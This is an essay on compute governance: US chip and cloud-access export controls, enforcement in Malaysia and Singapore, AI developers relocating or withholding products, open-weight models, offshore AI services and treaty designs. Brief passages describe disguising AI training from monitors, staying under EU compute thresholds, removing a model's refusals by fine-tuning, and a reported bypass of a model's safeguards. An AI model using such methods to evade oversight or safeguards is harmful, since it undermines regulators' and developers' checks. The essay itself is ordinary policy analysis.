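An H100 can perform about 990 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 990 × 8, or 15,800. The aggregate is the sum of the chips' TPPs. By National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s or 223 newer B300s would exceed the limit. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice that limit each year without a licence. The leading American companies use hundreds of thousands of AI chips, so a small Chinese customer could stay under the limit, but anyone training a frontier model would exceed it.

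Sellers must find out who their customer's customers are and who owns them. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation. This largely removes the "automatic deniability" that manufacturers had in the Khan case. Data centres that pool their capacity count as one, even if they are in different places. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

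The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show users. A data centre could claim to run such a system while training a model on the same chips, so somebody would have to check what the chips were doing. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But those results come from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work. Ansari also warns that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several.

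The legal basis for controlling cloud access is uncertain too. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over such access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The bill has not passed and will lapse in January 2027 if the outgoing Congress does not act. In August 2026 American Action Forum listed it with three related bills, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act.

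The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule's drafting. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A data-centre company that stands to lose its main customer would have good reason to challenge the rule in court.

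BIS also claims that some of this business was never lawful. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now says the rule always applied when a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data centre's capacity. It tells violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable, and companies that relied on the earlier advice about cloud services will probably agree.

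### Buying through a foreign subsidiary

Under the chip controls, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs the same kind of licence as its parent, because since October 2023 BIS has looked at where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The November rule adds checks on indirect ownership and control, because a company might otherwise spin off its foreign business and claim that the new owner is independent.

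One lawful version of this route is to buy or rent chips inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The November rule does not cover data centres on American soil either. A Chinese company may therefore be able to rent chips in Texas that it could rent in Malaysia only from a licensed supplier. American police can at least search a building in Texas, but BIS has few tools of its own to restrict remote access there. Rules based mainly on where goods go do not cover this business, just as they did not cover Aum Shinrikyo's purchases from Tokyo.

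Licensed purchases can also stay abroad. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each approved company could apparently buy up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. A company that wants to use its full allowance therefore needs a data centre in another country. Chinese companies may end up keeping chips, with American permission, in the countries where American officials worry about diversion.

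### How Malaysia, Singapore and the Emirates responded

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, transit or transship high-performance AI chips of American origin, building on its 2010 export-control law. Anyone who sends these chips through Malaysia without a permit now breaks Malaysian law, whereas SCOPE, the factory that supplied Khan's network, did not. The requirement does not affect rental, because rented chips stay in the country.

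Sixteen months later, the trade ministry still had no details of data centres' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose these details, and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling, and may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

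The ministry also lacked proper records of who was importing the chips. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the importers' names, The News International reported on 1 December (*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). A government would normally get such names from its own customs declarations, but perhaps these do not distinguish advanced AI servers from ordinary ones.

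Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many controlled chips they import. The government expects to present a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. Electricity figures would help inspectors find large clusters of chips, but as Ansari notes, they cannot tell from power use alone whether a data centre is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. They also cannot tell who the customer is. The number of imported chips may be more useful, because inspectors could compare it with the number they find in the building.

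Malaysia has much to lose from strict enforcement. Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the new American rule could lower 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case. The Malaysian government has promised to comply and to tell data centres not to serve blacklisted companies.

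Malaysia has also moved cautiously. Officials planned to notify the 117 approved data-centre projects only after the US government had formally told them its requirements, although the American rule was about to take effect (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). Waiting for clarification may be sensible because the rule is complicated, and it also suits a government that does not want to frighten investors.

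Still, the managerial theory of compliance fits Malaysia better now than it did before 2010. Malaysia already has a law and a permit system, but it lacks information that Nvidia, the data centres and American officials hold. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tougher licensing. Giving Malaysia a list of importers would be much easier for Washington and might achieve more, if Malaysian officials could keep it confidential and were willing to use it.

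Singapore has contributed mainly through its police. It has joined the American inspection of Megaspeed and opened its own inquiry into whether the company broke local law. An American listing can cut off a company's future supplies, but only Singapore can search premises and arrest people in its territory.

Chips going to the United Arab Emirates need an American licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Companies there therefore have a reason to satisfy American officials directly, whatever Emirati law requires. This arrangement is an improvement on the free zone that Khan's network used, but approving a company in advance does not show where its chips are a year later.

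### What the controls have achieved

The controls can work despite leakage if Chinese developers end up with less compute than they would otherwise have had, or pay more for it. Renting compute abroad and buying chips from smugglers are both presumably more expensive than ordering from Nvidia.

In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan reported that China's best models lagged behind American ones by several months or more, and that limited compute held back Chinese developers, especially start-ups. He blamed both export controls and a shortage of capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without any controls, Chinese companies would probably still have had less compute than their American rivals, so American policy cannot account for the whole gap.

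David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, made a stronger case to Congress that June. He said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, and that Huawei's newest chip still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. He also cited Institute for Progress estimates that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1–2% as many. Even if Huawei's output were five times the estimate, it would be less than an eighth of the US total.

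The main argument against the controls is that they helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. James reports that domestic chips led the Chinese market by August 2026. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company can lead a market without making a better product if its main rival is largely absent. China also wanted its own chip industry well before 2022.

Chinese companies needed more computing power and Washington was willing to sell them H200 chips, but Beijing kept most of the chips out to reduce its dependence on American technology. Years of American restrictions probably strengthened the case for that choice. They may also have made it hard to reverse, since an American offer to sell is less attractive if the next administration can withdraw it.

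The controls therefore seem to have delayed Chinese developers, but with some long-term drawbacks. DePue's claim, if true, would support this view, because Chinese developers would have little reason to seek out Blackwell chips if domestic ones were as good. The value of the delay depends on how the United States and others use it, and on whether China's chip industry would have caught up at a similar pace anyway.

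### Can a few producer states be enough?

Chipmaking equipment is the strongest test. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell China any of its most advanced machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light. In 2023, under American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands also began to require licences for other advanced chipmaking equipment. Companies in these two countries and the United States make most of the important machines.

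Jurisdiction shopping is less likely to succeed when there are so few sellers. In the invented example, cutting the number of countries from 20 to three lowers the buyer's chance of success from 64% to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If all three follow one common decision, the chance falls to 5%. The Netherlands can decide alone whether to allow sales of the machines that only ASML makes.

Chipmaking machines are also easier to track than chips. A lithography machine fills a room, ASML sells relatively few, and its own engineers install and maintain them. A front company could hardly repackage one in a free zone. Chips leave the factory by the million, and hundreds fit in a small warehouse. The producer states can therefore control machines largely on their own, but they need help from importing countries to control chips and from data-centre operators to control rented computing.

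Even the controls on chipmaking machines have gaps. Equipment that China bought before the licence rules took effect still works, and Chinese factories use older machines to make fairly advanced chips. Allen's warning about whether the allies are able and willing to enforce their rules also applies here. Huawei's low output is consistent with the machine controls working, but restrictions on high-bandwidth memory may explain part of it.

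A Chinese company can also avoid the need for chipmaking machines by designing a chip and having a foreign factory make it. The November rule gives factories fewer ways to treat such a chip as uncontrolled, but it also affects designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that companies in Israel cannot qualify as authorised designers and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Such disruption makes it harder to keep allies' support.

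China has chokepoints of its own, including gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in goods from chips to military equipment. In November 2026 it extended its pause on restricting exports of some of these minerals to the United States, but warned of unspecified countermeasures against the new chip rule. To keep their controls, producer states must agree among themselves and withstand such pressure.

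Ansari argues that the period in which a few chip manufacturers dominate is ending. Chips that measure their own use could make it easier to enforce limits after a sale, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

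## AI developers and national AI laws: moving, withholding and publishing

Chip controls limit who can train a powerful AI model. A growing number of laws also require developers to take steps before releasing one, such as testing it for dangerous abilities. A developer that dislikes these requirements can move to another country, keep its product out of the strict country's market, or publish the model so that anyone can run it. It can also stay and argue against the requirements, as most large developers seem to have done so far.

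### A game between regulators and companies

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which each player anticipates the others' replies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that faces tougher enforcement can withdraw from the market.

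The game within one country can therefore end in no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. The three academics give Google and Meta leaving China because of its censorship laws as examples of withdrawal. Google did move its search engine out of mainland China in 2010, but Meta is a doubtful example because China had already blocked Facebook in 2009.

Invented numbers can illustrate a developer's choice between complying, evading and withdrawing. Suppose a market is worth 100 to a developer, compliance costs 30, and the fine for evasion is 300. If the chance of a fine is 5%, the expected fine is 15, so evasion is cheaper. At 20%, the expected fine is 60, so the developer complies. If compliance instead costs 120, the developer will never comply, and it will withdraw once the chance of a fine exceeds one in three. Tougher enforcement therefore produces compliance only if complying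 costs less than the market is worth.

When several countries are involved, governments also compete for investment, and companies play them off against each other. The table lists the four global outcomes that Lancieri and colleagues distinguish, with the examples they give.

| Global outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion | Strict consumer protection in the EU beside looser American rules |
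| Harmonisation | Governments align their rules or recognise each other's | Merger review by competition authorities |
| Unilateral imposition, or the "Brussels effect" | Companies follow one strict market's rules worldwide | Apple's switch to USB-C chargers after an EU mandate |
| Fragmentation | Companies build separate products for each market or leave some markets | China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems |

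They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules in areas such as compute and training data but cooperate where they benefit. The academic version, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), adds that countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules. Several of these outcomes can coexist, so it is hard to think of an event that would contradict the model. Its prediction that European rules are unlikely to become a world standard soon is easier to test.

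In the game, the company alone decides whether to withdraw. That assumption is reasonable for a foreign market, but a developer may need the government's permission to leave its home country.

### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the US executive branch could stop such a company from leaving and probably would. The essay is about a company that wants to escape American power altogether, which is much harder than registering a holding company abroad. The company would have to move its chips, money, staff and intellectual property, because a developer that still rented American data centres would still be subject to US government orders.

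Taking AI chips out of the country counts as an export even if their owner stays the same, so the government could refuse a licence. Smuggling would not be a way around this. Redwood Research estimates that a frontier company would have to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. If the company left its chips behind, it would need new ones from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software.

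The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to cut off a relocating company's money. If he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act allows him to freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, without approval from Congress. A relocation would almost certainly involve some foreign bank, landlord or supplier, and any international bank that wanted to keep its American business would have to refuse to deal with the company.

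Staff are harder to keep in the country, since they could emigrate with their own savings. But Redwood Research doubts they could compete using only what they remembered. They would have to leave behind the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. If a highly capable model appeared abroad without a long training run, people would suspect that the staff had taken the weights.

The essay predates an event that tested part of its argument. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to bar all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

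Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaws this exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after more than two weeks of talks.

The order supports Redwood Research's view that the executive branch will act quickly against a leading developer without waiting for Congress. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block chip sales to China, but that this one was unprecedented in breadth.

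Its legality is less certain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a foreigner who gets an answer to a prompt has received an export, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department's earlier advice on rented computing supports that view. The department might reply that a rival can train its own model on enough answers, a method called distillation. But American rules exempt the release of finished programs to foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them.

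These doubts weaken Redwood Research's argument less than they might seem. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls, and a departing company would have to copy them to another country. The emergency-powers law looks like a weaker basis for stopping a move, because it does not let the president restrict "informational materials", which might include a model or its answers. The government could still block the export of the chips, and a company that won in court would have lost months while its competitors kept training.

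The argument could fail more easily if the move were slow. A developer could put its new data centres and staff abroad for several years without announcing that it was leaving. Redwood Research expects the government to notice and object, but says it found no good estimates of where each developer's compute is. Without them, nobody outside the companies can say how much each one depends on the United States.

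Talented people can also leave to found or join a foreign company. The founders of Mistral, a French developer, came from Google DeepMind and Meta. American officials tolerated that, and they would find it hard to justify stopping individual researchers from leaving. Such departures would spread expertise to other countries even if no American company moved.

The June order also gave other governments a reason to offer to host Anthropic. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Proell, asked the European Commission to explore establishing the company in the EU, according to Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic amid US restrictions*. He did not explain how this could work. An American order could make a developer want to leave the US, but the export powers behind it would also make leaving difficult.

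### Threats to leave and actual moves

Many people predict that strict rules will drive AI companies away. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, by the industry group ACT | The App Association, warns that capital and talent will migrate if the United States copies European regulation. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* says that developers might move to countries with fewer restrictions. Neither gives an example of an AI developer that has moved for this reason. ACT also has an obvious interest in lighter rules.

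OpenAI made the best-known threat to leave a jurisdiction over an AI law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Reuters report from May 2023 in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. Within days, Altman said it had no plans to leave. The EU passed the act the following year, and OpenAI stayed. Altman may have meant the threat or may have been bargaining over a draft law. Redwood Research thinks American developers can no longer bargain this way at home, since the government could call their bluff.

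People have moved more readily than companies. Peter Steinberger, the Austrian creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, left Europe in early 2026 to join OpenAI in the United States. Dagens' *OpenClaw founder criticizes Europe’s tech climate as he relocates to the US* reports that he blamed European labour law and regulation for making it hard to build a large company. He complained mainly about working hours and attitudes to ambitious projects, so a weaker AI Act might not have kept him. He was also joining one of the world's leading AI companies, and Europe has few of those.

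Some companies have moved in the opposite direction. Euronews reports in *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) that a German start-up spent millions to move its parent company out of the United States. Even changing where a company is registered can evidently be expensive when it has investors and contracts.

American developers are also expanding in Britain, which has lighter AI rules than the EU but more regulation of online services than the Trump administration likes. Anthropic announced London offices for 800 employees, and OpenAI said it would double its London staff of 200, according to *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (Shehadi, 2026). In the same month, OpenAI shelved a British data centre because of uncertain copyright law and high energy costs. A single law is unlikely to decide where both offices and data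 centres go, because offices depend on where skilled people live and data centres depend heavily on the price of electricity.

Within the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI. Moving between states is much easier than leaving the country, and in *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) expected states to compete as havens for AI, as Delaware does for company registration and South Dakota for trusts. But a company gains little by moving its headquarters to Texas if the law it dislikes covers any model it offers to Californians. To escape that law, it would also have to give up its customers in California or evade the law from Texas. No frontier developer seems to have moved its headquarters because of one of these laws, and such a move would have been major news.

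Developers have fought state laws in court instead. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado from enforcing a law on AI systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law* reports that xAI calls the law an unconstitutional restriction on speech. A lawsuit costs far less than a relocation, and if the company wins, it can avoid the law's duties and keep its customers in the state. The game doesn't include a lawsuit as a separate step, although suing may be the most attractive move for an American company.

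*Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic urged Newsom to let the state ask courts to block seriously risky models. This is consistent with the company's position in June, when it objected to how the government had blocked its models but accepted that a government should have such a power under a clear statute. A company with a large safety staff may also find strict rules easier to bear than its smaller rivals do.

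### Products kept out of Europe

Withholding a product costs much less than moving, because the developer keeps its staff, chips and other markets. Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta have postponed or skipped European launches of their newest models, blaming unclear law.

Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months after launching it in the United States and Britain. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU, and most European iPhone owners got them the following spring, about five months after Americans. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming models that handle images as well as text in the EU.

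The AI Act does not explain all of these delays, since its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and data protection law was the main obstacle for Google. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 in response to the Italian data protection authority. Companies may exaggerate the legal difficulty, since a delayed product gives European voters a reason to dislike the law. But the delays were real, and most ended with a launch, which suggests that the companies needed time to adapt or negotiate and found the market worth the effort.

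The delays are evidence against the strong version of the Brussels effect. A company adopts one market's rule everywhere only if making separate versions costs more than following the rule where it isn't required. Apple would have needed two designs and two production lines to keep its old charging socket outside Europe. An AI company can switch off a feature for European users with much less effort, so the EU's rule may change only what Europeans can use.

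The effect depends on whether a company can divide its product, as well as on the size of the market. It is more plausible for duties that apply while a developer is training a model. Training a separate European model would be very expensive, so a rule about training data or safety tests could influence the one model that a company sells everywhere. An assistant can store messages differently for European users, so a rule about storage need not affect users elsewhere.

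### What the EU can enforce against foreign developers

The AI Act's duties apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

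A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, so that regulators have someone to contact. But European officials cannot search an office in San Francisco or Beijing, so their power over a foreign developer comes mostly from what it could lose in Europe. They have considerable power over a developer with European customers, offices and bank accounts, but little over one with none of these.

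A developer can also avoid the act's heaviest duties without moving, by keeping a model's training below the threshold that triggers them. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes research by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer can stay below such a limit and still produce a highly capable model. The developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones or expand one. It can also let a model use more computing power after training, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best.

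Ansari illustrates the last method with a model that needs 10^26 calculations in training to gain an ability it can use in a single pass. A model trained with a hundredth of that might match it by working longer on each question. Only the first model would exceed the European threshold, although both could do the same thing. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it first has to find out what the model can do. Staying below the threshold in this way is regulatory evasion as the game defines it, and a developer can do it without breaking the law.

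### Why an open-weight model crosses borders

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it, monitor it or switch it off. In June, an order sent by letter from one government made two models unavailable worldwide within hours. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* claims that export controls can function only where physical chokepoints exist. This is too strong for a model like Fable, since Anthropic controlled access to it and the order took effect, but the claim fits open-weight models much better.

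A model's weights are a file of numbers. Once a developer publishes the file, people in other countries can copy, share and run it without asking the developer. A government that considers the model too dangerous can forbid its own companies to host or use it, but it cannot delete copies abroad and will have trouble finding private copies at home. Publication therefore depends mainly on the law of the country where the developer works, even though it can have consequences anywhere.

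American export rules make it easier for American developers to publish model weights, because they exempt software that is already widely available. A company that publishes its weights may therefore face less export control than one that keeps them on its own servers, although an attacker can do more with published weights.

Developers can use a licence to withhold an open-weight model from certain places, but this works best on the users who worry regulators least. The licence for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, does not grant rights to people who live in the EU or companies based there. A large European company will probably comply because Meta could sue it, but a criminal who downloads the model has little reason to.

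Built-in safeguards have a similar weakness. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Ansari explains that someone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further. A cloud company can still check its customers and monitor what they do on its machines, but these checks don't apply when someone runs the model on a private computer. Of 20 ways to control deployed AI models, Ansari judges that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state.

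Hardware partly limits this freedom. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so many users will rent machines from a company that could report them. But smaller models run on consumer hardware, and developers keep making them more capable.

How much all this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Chan estimates that China lags the United States by a similar amount, although this compares countries rather than open and closed models.

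Such estimates can mislead because a developer can tune a model to do well on known tests without making it equally good at real work. They also leave out closed models that the public cannot use. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected partners, so the frontier was further ahead than a ranking of public models would have shown. An average lag is also a poor guide to danger, which depends on when an open model first becomes good enough for a particular harmful task. If a closed model reaches that point first, software companies or health agencies can prepare until an open model catches up.

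Only a few countries have developers that can train a near-frontier model, so those countries could prevent such a model's release if they all agreed to. But one dissenting country would be enough to make the model available to everyone, as in the invented example where the buyer knows which country has lax rules. Ansari also cites Gomes's warning that restricting access to open models without similar controls on hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

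### Offshore AI services

Nussbaum, an academic and former intelligence analyst, predicted in 2023 that AI would develop an offshore industry like the one in finance. In his example, a company wants to sell election disinformation but cannot legally do so at home. It uses a holding company in Bermuda to run a model licensed from an Irish firm, on data bought in a country with weak privacy law, in a rented data centre in Brazil. The profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. An investigator would need help from all of these places.

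Nussbaum also compared AI with shipping. Many owners register their ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid taxes, safety rules and labour standards at home. He reasoned that if regulators cannot prevent this with ships, which are enormous and easy to track, they will find AI systems even harder to control. The comparison omits that a port can still inspect a foreign ship when it docks. A country can similarly regulate a foreign AI service when it deals with customers there, if the risk of being caught deters the service's operator.

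ClothOff, an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, fits his forecast fairly well. In October 2025, a teenager in New Jersey sued its operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands, after a classmate allegedly used the app on her picture. Her lawyers believe the people behind the company are in Belarus. American law may well cover the harm, because the victim lives in New Jersey. But a judgment will achieve little if no court can reach the operators or their money. Even delivering court papers abroad can be difficult, as Dutch prosecutors found with Khan.

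The case is weaker evidence for the rest of the forecast. Nussbaum expected countries to compete for such business by weakening their rules, but there is no sign that the British Virgin Islands or Belarus set out to attract AI companies. The islands already had a long-standing, secretive company register, which Intellexa also used. ClothOff's operators seem to have used the existing offshore system rather than one built for AI. They also did not need a frontier model, since making fake nudes takes only modest technology.

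Nussbaum recognised that the most capable systems belonged to large companies with much to lose, and expected the danger to grow as models became smaller and cheaper. That view is still reasonable. An offshore operator can already run a service that people use to humiliate schoolgirls. To offer help with serious cyberattacks, it would need money for computing power and either a capable open-weight model, a stolen one, or access to a company's model under a false identity.

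He expected governments to make technology companies check their customers, much as banks must check for money laundering. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips does something similar for data centres. App stores, payment companies and web hosts can also cut off an offshore service without knowing who owns it. Nussbaum warned that this approach may work no better than the fight against money laundering, which has not gone very well. It would still make a harmful service harder to find and pay for, and a schoolboy would give up sooner than a government seeking missiles.

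### Does fear of losing to rivals justify weaker rules?

Advocates of weaker rules argue that if one country slows its AI developers and a rival does not, someone will still develop the dangerous capability. The careful country will then have less influence over how anyone uses it, and may lose a military advantage. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". For Americans the rival is usually China. OpenAI warned the US government a month after Vance's speech that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

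Abiri, a law professor in China, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow development significantly, and that greater speed makes a country more secure on balance.

Abiri argues that a lead is unlikely to last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. A country that gave up its safety rules for a temporary lead would soon have neither. However, his figures predate the strongest models of 2026, and Feith's estimates of chip production suggest that a gap in computing power can stay wide while a benchmark gap closes. Rapid catching up also weakens the case for domestic rules in one respect, because a country's safety tests do not cover a foreign model that is nearly as good.

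Abiri's argument about the cost of rules relies heavily on environmental regulation. He cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that such regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This is evidence against the idea that all regulation ruins an industry. But an AI developer that spends a year adapting to a rule might lose to a competitor that improves every few months, a risk that factory owners adapting to a pollution limit do not usually face.

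His argument about security is stronger. A country that removes safeguards exposes its own people to cyberattacks and biological attacks that its companies' models might make easier. Winning a race against China would not protect Americans from a criminal using an American model. Supporters of deregulation could reply that the same criminal will soon have a Chinese open-weight model. If so, an American rule would protect people for some months, not permanently, and its value would depend on whether anyone used that time to prepare.

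The two sides could agree on more if they discussed particular rules. A duty to report serious incidents barely delays a new model, and protecting the weights against theft helps a country keep its lead. Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with British and American government agencies in the weeks before its release, so serious testing does not have to take a year. With a long pause in training, however, a leading country could lose its whole advantage if rivals carried on. The fear of losing is therefore a serious argument against a country pausing alone, but a weak one against rules that delay a model by days or weeks.

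American developers also faced restrictions, despite having few formal rules. The Trump administration cancelled its predecessor's AI safety measures in January 2025, then took two of the country's most advanced models off the market without a public process. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives who had supported deregulation called the crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Anthropic lost access to its best models for 18 days, which it could not have planned for as it could for a legally required test.

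## International coordination on frontier AI

A government that fears losing to a rival might restrict its AI developers only if the rival does the same. But many AI rules work in one country regardless of what others do, and negotiating over them wastes time. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to decide which rules need other countries' cooperation.

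### Which rules need other countries

States may cooperate on frontier AI for four reasons. Harm may cross borders, companies may exploit differences between countries' rules, some governments may lack the capacity to oversee AI on their own, and incompatible rules may force a developer to test and document the same model several times.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe a case in which harm could easily cross borders. Researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far more toxic. A poisoner in any country could use such a list, though someone would still have to make the substances.

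Dennis and colleagues apply their four factors to nine policy areas. They find strong benefits from international rules in five: oversight of compute providers, content provenance (showing where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring, and protocols for managing risk. They find lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution, and bias mitigation.

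Most of this ranking makes sense. A Chinese company refused by one data centre can rent from another abroad, and all other countries can learn from an incident in one. A biased hiring system mainly harms applicants in the place where it is used by an employer, who is subject to local law.

Chip distribution's low ranking is more surprising. Perhaps a few producer states can restrict chips without wide agreement, so additional countries matter less. But Malaysia had to ask Washington who was importing Nvidia's chips, which suggests that cooperation with transit countries matters more than the ranking implies.

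ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a 2024 report from the UN's telecommunications agency, draws the line differently. It lists data privacy and cross-border data flows among the matters that countries might regulate internationally, along with AI in warfare, which is not one of the nine areas. The four factors cover why states might want to cooperate, but not how dangerous a problem is or how likely states are to agree on it.

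Cooperation also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists limits on national sovereignty, less experimentation with different rules, slow negotiations between countries with different priorities, and less freedom to adapt rules to local institutions. Losing experimentation matters a great deal now because nobody knows which safety tests work best.

Slow negotiation is a particular problem for rules that set numerical thresholds. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If a treaty took three years to negotiate and the trend continued, frontier training runs would by then use 64 times as much compute. A threshold that originally covered only the most advanced models would cover many ordinary ones. The EU's threshold has the same weakness, but the AI Act provides a way to update it. Countries would do better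 to agree on a procedure for setting thresholds than on a permanent figure.

### A treaty, a club or voluntary norms

| Design | Whom it binds | How an outsider could undercut it | What someone would have to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | Every state that ratifies it | Stay out and host developers or data centres | That no member is secretly training a model above the agreed limit |
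| Club of countries that host the main developers and chip suppliers | Its members, which can put pressure on others through chips and market access | Use smuggled, rented or domestic chips, or modify an open-weight model | Where the members' chips are and who uses them |
| Voluntary norms | Nobody | Ignore them, as a signatory also can | Whether governments and companies do what they promised |

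Several treaty proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. Ansari describes one by Belfield that includes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button", with a registry of chips, licences that work offline, and a limit on how many calculations a chip can perform.

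A treaty binds only the states that join it. Staying out becomes more valuable as more states join, because fewer countries are left to compete for developers who want to avoid the treaty's limits. The Security Council bound every state with Resolution 1540, but the United States and China can each veto any similar resolution on AI.

A club of countries needs fewer signatures and could deny chips to outsiders, which would give other countries a reason to follow its rules. It would help less against small-scale misuse. The toxic-molecule search, for example, required a small company's researchers and a few hours of computing, so limits on frontier training would not have affected it.

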